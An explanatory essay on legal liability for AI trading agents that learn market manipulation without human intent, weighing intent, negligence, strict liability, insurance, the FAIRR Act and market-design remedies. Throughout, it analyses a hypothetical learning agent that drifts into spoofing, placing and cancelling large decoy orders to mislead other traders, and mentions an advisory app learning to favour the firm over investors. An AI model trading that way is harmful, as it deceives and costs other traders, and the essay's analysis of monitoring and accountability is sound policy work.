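When the twelve-day market maker spoofs, other traders lose the same amount whether or not anyone at the firm knows. But Rule 10b-5 and the futures spoofing ban depend on someone's state of mind, and the traders can rarely sue for negligence over purely financial losses. Some proposals from scholars and lawmakers would make it easier to hold the firm liable afterwards, and others would try to keep dangerous agents from trading at all.

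### What a firm would do under each rule

Suppose a firm can run a learning agent with or without close monitoring. Without monitoring, the agent earns $3 million more a year, but each year it has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm to other traders, an expected harm of $5 million a year. Monitoring costs $1 million a year and removes the risk.

The table compares the firm's expected results with the monitored agent's trading profit. It assumes nobody at the firm knows about the harm in advance, and that victims recover their losses whenever the rule entitles them to.

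| Rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | +$3 million | −$1 million | No monitoring |
| Strict liability | −$2 million | −$1 million | Monitoring |
| Negligence | −$2 million | −$1 million | Monitoring |

Under the intent rule, monitoring costs the firm $4 million a year and brings no legal benefit. It may even add legal risk, because an alert can give someone at the firm the knowledge that a prosecutor needs to prove. Under strict liability, the firm would monitor because it would have to pay for the harm. It would also monitor under negligence, because under Learned Hand's formula it is careless to refuse a $4 million precaution against $5 million of expected harm.

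Strict liability and negligence can give different results. If the possible harm were $35 million, the expected harm would be $3.5 million, and the firm would do better without monitoring under either rule. Under strict liability, it would still have to compensate any victims. Under negligence, the result would depend on whether the court counted the $3 million of lost profit as a cost of monitoring. If it did, monitoring would cost more than the expected harm it prevents, and the victims would get nothing. If it counted only the $1 million direct cost, the firm would have been careless and would have to pay. A court should probably ignore profit that comes from misleading people, but it would first have to work out how much that was.

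A firm's incentive to monitor depends on enforcement as much as on the rule. If victims recovered only half the time in the original example, the unmonitored agent would leave the firm $500,000 ahead. Monitoring would be the better choice only if victims recovered more than 80 percent of the time.

### Defining manipulation by conduct or effect

Gina-Gail Fletcher, a law professor, argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that the scienter requirement weakens deterrence. An algorithm can't have scienter, and it is often almost impossible to establish what the people behind it intended. Fletcher would give more weight to the harm that trading does to the market. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl also favour a definition of manipulation centred on harm, and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation already defines it largely by its effects.

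A definition of manipulation based on conduct would list forbidden order patterns, while one based on effects would cover anything that distorts prices or misleads traders. A regulator can prove conduct from the order log alone, but an effects test is more useful against a learning agent that finds a strategy nobody has described.

However, effects are hard to measure. Suppose a share falls from $20.00 to $19.90 while an agent is spoofing. An expert estimates from the movements of similar shares that it would have fallen by 6 cents anyway, give or take 5. The agent's effect is probably about 4 cents, but it could be zero. In a simulation like the benchmark experiment, researchers can rerun the market without the manipulator, which is impossible on a real exchange.

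Other programs make it even harder to isolate one agent's effect. *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) describes a faulty Goldman Sachs algorithm that bought about 800,000 option contracts in 17 minutes. Other traders kept dealing with it although the volume was clearly abnormal, so they may have contributed to the disruption. A regulator can avoid some of these problems if, as in the EU, it needs to prove only that such orders are likely to mislead. The exact loss can then be left to a claim for damages.

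A conduct test is more likely than an intent test to flag honest market makers, who also cancel orders after a trade. Suppose one order sequence in 1,000 is spoofing, and the test flags 99 percent of spoofing sequences and 1 percent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 sequences, it would flag 99 that are spoofing and 999 that are honest. Requiring a frequent pattern, as FINRA does, would remove most of these errors.

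A firm should also be able to show a legitimate reason for the orders. No trader can explain a learned strategy, but the firm can test whether the large orders would be worth placing in a simulated market where nobody reacts to them. If the orders are profitable only when they mislead people, the firm will struggle to show a legitimate reason for them.

The definition also has to deal with disruptive practices that many firms use. Yadav notes that sending and cancelling huge numbers of orders can be the cheapest way to carry out a lawful strategy, and that Rule 10b-5 rarely covers it because the trader's main purpose is legitimate. In one case Yadav cites from the market research firm Nanex, Citadel Securities sent 65,000 orders to buy 100 shares of Penn National Gaming in under a minute and cancelled them all. Citadel said its algorithm had sent such orders by mistake, and regulators accepted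 this. A conduct rule could cover these orders without proof of motive, but it would also treat firms that had only been clumsy as manipulators.

### Judging software by an objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. They would keep intent requirements for people but not for their use of software. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a statute requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to act reasonably. Where the law is already stricter, as it is for fiduciaries, that stricter standard would also apply to AI.

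Under this approach, a court could presume that the twelve-day market maker intended to mislead traders, because placing large orders and almost always cancelling them foreseeably has that effect. The firm would be liable if it had designed or monitored the agent unreasonably. A firm that had tested the agent properly and stopped it on the first evening would probably not be liable.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring valuable behaviour. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant had some understanding that the statements were threatening. Without this requirement, other people might censor themselves for fear of prosecution. These reasons don't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect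 and can't be intimidated.

This is less convincing for markets, because the firm behind the program can be intimidated. It might offer worse prices, or switch its agent off in a turbulent market, when other traders most need someone to trade with. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, so they don't address this risk. They could reply that a reasonable firm would have little to fear, but that depends on whether the firm can predict what a court will consider reasonable.

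The proposal also goes further than its general principle. A human trader who carelessly places and cancels misleading orders has not committed spoofing, but a firm whose agent did the same could be liable, so the firm would have a heavier duty because it used software. This is partly justified, since a program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. But it could also encourage firms to have an employee approve every order without really looking at it.

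In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They cite experiments in which agents persistently pursued goals and formed their own strategies. They would use agency law to attribute the conduct to others, without making the AI a legal person.

This would remove the need to find an employee who knew about the spoofing. But it is unclear whether the twelve-day market maker has a goal that could count as intent. It persistently places orders and cancels them, but only because one number is higher than another. Two judges could reasonably weigh these facts differently, so a firm would find it hard to predict whether it would be held responsible.

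### Negligence

More simply, Congress could make it an offence to fail to take reasonable care to prevent an agent from manipulating the market. This would have the greatest effect in futures law, which has no manipulation offence based on negligence. Regulators would no longer need to prove what anyone knew, and careful firms would have a defence.

Yadav doubts that negligence works well for automated trading. Programmers can't predict exactly what a market will do, so even careful firms will make mistakes. If regulators tolerate many of these mistakes, firms have little reason to control their algorithms. If regulators tolerate only a few, they will have more potential defendants than they can pursue and will probably act only in the worst cases. One study that Yadav cites counted 18,520 very brief price spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011.

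Yadav also worries that firms would trade more riskily to recover the cost of precautions. This seems doubtful, because a firm that could earn more by taking risks would have a reason to do so whatever its precautions cost. Contagion is a more serious problem. Trading programs react to each other within milliseconds and often in similar ways, so a small error by a reasonable firm can cause large losses that nobody has to pay for.

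These objections are stronger for sudden crashes than for spoofing. A firm can't test for every possible crash, but it can search its order log for a pattern that regulators described years ago. Negligence would be harder to apply to a new form of manipulation, which a reasonable firm might not know to look for.

### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability would avoid arguments about how much monitoring is enough. A firm would pay for harm caused by its agent's manipulation however careful the firm had been, much as SEBI makes regulated firms in India solely responsible for the AI output they rely on. This only works if manipulation is defined without intent, because otherwise the agent's conduct may not count as manipulation.

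The rule gives firms a reason to take precautions that a court would never think of. It also covers the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. If monitoring reduced the yearly chance of harm in the first example to 1 percent instead of zero, the expected harm would still be $500,000 a year. Strict liability would make the firm bear that loss, which negligence would leave with other traders.

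Honest market makers would have to recover this cost through their prices. A firm that traded 500 million shares a year could do so by earning an extra tenth of a cent per share. The cost probably wouldn't drive it out of the market, but it would be much higher if courts often mistook honest trading for manipulation.

Yadav compares trading firms with a toy manufacturer that expects 5 percent of its toys to be defective. The manufacturer can estimate the resulting claims and set money aside, but a trading firm can't predict when a crash will happen or how large it will be. Strict liability can still be useful, because even a firm that can't estimate its losses knows that order limits and an off switch will reduce them.

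A bigger problem is that some firms can't pay. A firm with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected liability for the unmonitored agent is only $1 million a year. It would make $2 million without monitoring but lose $1 million with it. In this example, any firm with less than $40 million to lose would choose not to monitor. If a mistake could ruin a firm anyway, Yadav asks, "why not go for broke?" Negligence has the same problem, because a careless firm can also be too poor to pay.

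Regulators could require such firms to carry $50 million of insurance. An insurer that could see how the agent was run might charge $5 million a year for an unmonitored agent and almost nothing for a monitored one. Even the small firm would then save money by monitoring. But if the insurer couldn't tell which agents were monitored and charged everyone the same premium, the firm would again be $4 million better off without monitoring. The insurer would therefore need access to the firm's logs and tests. It would have little claims history for learning agents, so its first premiums might be little better than guesses.

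### Presumed fault in the FAIRR Act

Section 7 of the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (FAIRR Act) would have presumed that a firm was at fault but given careful firms a defence. U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the bill in December 2023. Anyone who deployed an AI model, directly or indirectly, would have been "deemed to satisfy the scienter, other state of mind, or negligence requirements" of federal securities law for everything the model did. The bill exempted anyone who "took reasonable steps" to prevent the conduct and its outcome, for example by enforcing suitable written policies.

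This would have made the four-step defence based on missing scienter almost useless in a civil securities case. The wording also suggests that the firm would have to prove its own care, although this isn't explicit in the bill. That would be sensible, because the firm has the saved parameters, test results and alerts. It would also give firms a strong reason to keep their records, since a firm that overwrote them every night would struggle to prove its care. California's AB 316 is much weaker, since it removes the excuse that an AI acted autonomously but doesn't presume fault.

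The 2023 bill had several weaknesses. It applied only to securities law, so it would have left the futures spoofing ban unchanged. Its phrase "directly or indirectly" could have covered a Robinhood customer who connects an outside agent, and expecting that customer to maintain written compliance policies makes little sense. The bill would also have held a careless firm liable for fraud, with the same penalties as a firm that planned it. A defence based on written policies can reward good paperwork, though the bill did require firms to enforce their policies.

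The bill would have prevented contracts from waiving developers' civil liability for design defects that led to securities violations. This could have helped a firm whose vendor released a dangerous update. The bill would also have allowed up to triple the usual civil penalty for violations that used machine-manipulated media, but not for other AI trading.

The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Warner and Kennedy reintroduced it as S. 5358 on August 6, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee (U.S. Senate, *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, 2026).

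The new version may rely more on regulation than on presumed fault. According to *FAIRR Act*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, the SEC would have 180 days to issue rules on testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits on AI use, and firms couldn't use AI to break or avoid securities laws. The summary mentions no presumption of scienter. It lists brokers, dealers and companies that issue securities among those covered, but not investment advisers, so a firm like Two Sigma might be outside the new rules.

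### Prevention through design, markets and brokers

Liability rules take effect only after someone has suffered harm, and a bankrupt firm can't compensate them. Yadav therefore favours changing the structure of markets.

Licensing, the most direct form of prevention, would require an exchange or regulator to approve each agent before release, as Indian exchanges do for retail algorithms. This could keep out an agent that already spoofs, but not one that learns to spoof twelve days after release, unless the licence also limited what the agent could learn. Licensing also favours large developers that can afford it.

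*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the laws that apply to humans. This is difficult when the law depends on intent. If an agent has no intentions, it can't break an instruction not to place orders with the intent to cancel them, whatever orders it places. Its developer would have to specify the forbidden conduct instead, and would face the same problem of separating spoofing from honest cancellations.

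Exchanges could make spoofing less profitable by charging a fee for each cancelled large order. A fee of 0.5 would cut the twelve-day agent's reward for spoofing from 1.4 to 0.9, less than it earns by quoting, so it would never switch to spoofing. The exchange wouldn't need to know anything about the agent or its developer. But an honest market maker that cancelled a large order after bad news would pay the same fee, and would probably offer worse prices to cover it.

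A minimum time before cancellation would have exposed Coscia's large orders to being filled, since almost none of them stayed open for more than a second. It has a similar drawback, though, because it would also stop honest traders from withdrawing outdated prices.

Exchanges could also change how they match orders. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for example every tenth of a second. They wanted to stop traders from competing on speed. Because orders would stay hidden until the batch was matched, other traders would also have less chance to react to a decoy order. Orders left over from one batch could still mislead people if the exchange displayed them before the next.

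Brokers can act as gatekeepers by blocking suspicious orders, as the Market Access Rule already requires to some extent. Each broker knows its own customers well but cannot see the whole market. If an agent sends its large orders through one broker and its small orders through another, neither broker sees the full pattern. Regulators can combine the records, though Yadav warns that the volume and complexity of market data make this expensive. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that the CFTC is building AI tools for this purpose.

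### Compensation, fines and prison

These proposals are easier to defend when they lead to compensation than when they lead to punishment. If an agent earns $100,000 by misleading traders, making the firm return the money doesn't require anyone to deserve blame, because the firm only loses a profit it should never have had. But returning the money may not fully compensate the victims, since manipulation can cost others far more than it earns, as it did in Byrd's spoofing experiment.

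A fine is harder to justify for a firm that took every reasonable precaution. Supporters could answer that the firm chose to run a risky system, and that civil fines are part of the cost of doing so. That may be acceptable for a company, but a finding of fraud can also end a manager's career. A separate civil offence for failing to control software would avoid calling careless people fraudsters.

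Criminal law sets firmer limits. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge told the jury in a homicide case that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held this instruction unconstitutional because jurors could have thought prosecutors did not have to prove intent. Ayres and Balkin propose a similar presumption for programs. If prosecutors used it to convict a manager of a crime that requires intent, they would face the same problem. So would prosecutors who relied on the presumption in the 2023 FAIRR bill, which did not distinguish between civil and criminal cases.

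Congress can create crimes that don't require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. But Park was fined $250, whereas spoofing can bring up to ten years in prison. It would be much harder to justify imprisoning a manager for a strategy that an agent learned without the manager's knowledge.

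### Action by Congress and regulators

The SEC has abandoned the proposal that came closest to regulating drift in advisory systems. In 2023 it proposed that brokers and advisers evaluate the predictive technology they use with investors for conflicts of interest, and eliminate or neutralize the effect of any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. Firms would have had to test the technology before using it, before any material modification, and periodically afterwards. If a firm's investment app learned to recommend whatever earned the firm the most, the firm would have had to correct this even though nobody had intended it. The rule probably wouldn't have covered the twelve-day market maker, because it doesn't advise or interact with the firm's investors.

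The SEC withdrew its proposed rule on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive data analytics on June 12, 2025. It doesn't intend to issue a final version and would have to start again with a new proposal (SEC, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). The agency dropped 13 other proposals the same day (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025), so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what it thinks about liability without intent. Senator Mike Rounds had criticized the rule for its cost, especially to smaller firms (MeriTalk, *AI Sandbox Bill Touches Back Down in House, Senate*).

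The U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), sponsored by Rounds, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would let firms run approved AI experiments "without expectation of enforcement actions". Supporters expect regulators to learn from these tests. A similar provision appears in a draft of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a crypto bill that Congress failed to pass before the November 2026 elections. In a letter to Senate leaders, Common Cause et al. (2026) objected that the provision offered "sweeping exemptions" with too few safeguards. Their main concern was discrimination in housing and lending, but testing a trading agent would also raise the question of who compensates other traders if the experiment goes wrong.

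Other bills would increase liability or regulation. Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create separate liability for developers and deployers of AI products and restrict unconscionable limits on that liability. The Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let agencies write rules for algorithms likely to contribute materially to violations of the laws those agencies enforce. That could let the SEC or CFTC require safeguards before anyone breaks a law, without redefining manipulation.

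The CFTC has not yet chosen an approach. At a forum on October 28, 2026, its chairman, Michael Selig, asked who is accountable for software that trades crypto for its users, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asked the industry for suggestions. A news summary alongside WatersTechnology's *Fighting FAIRR* adds that Selig expects governance rules soon and thinks algorithms for trading or advice will need guardrails. Such rules could require firms to monitor their agents, but only Congress can remove the word "intent" from the spoofing statute.
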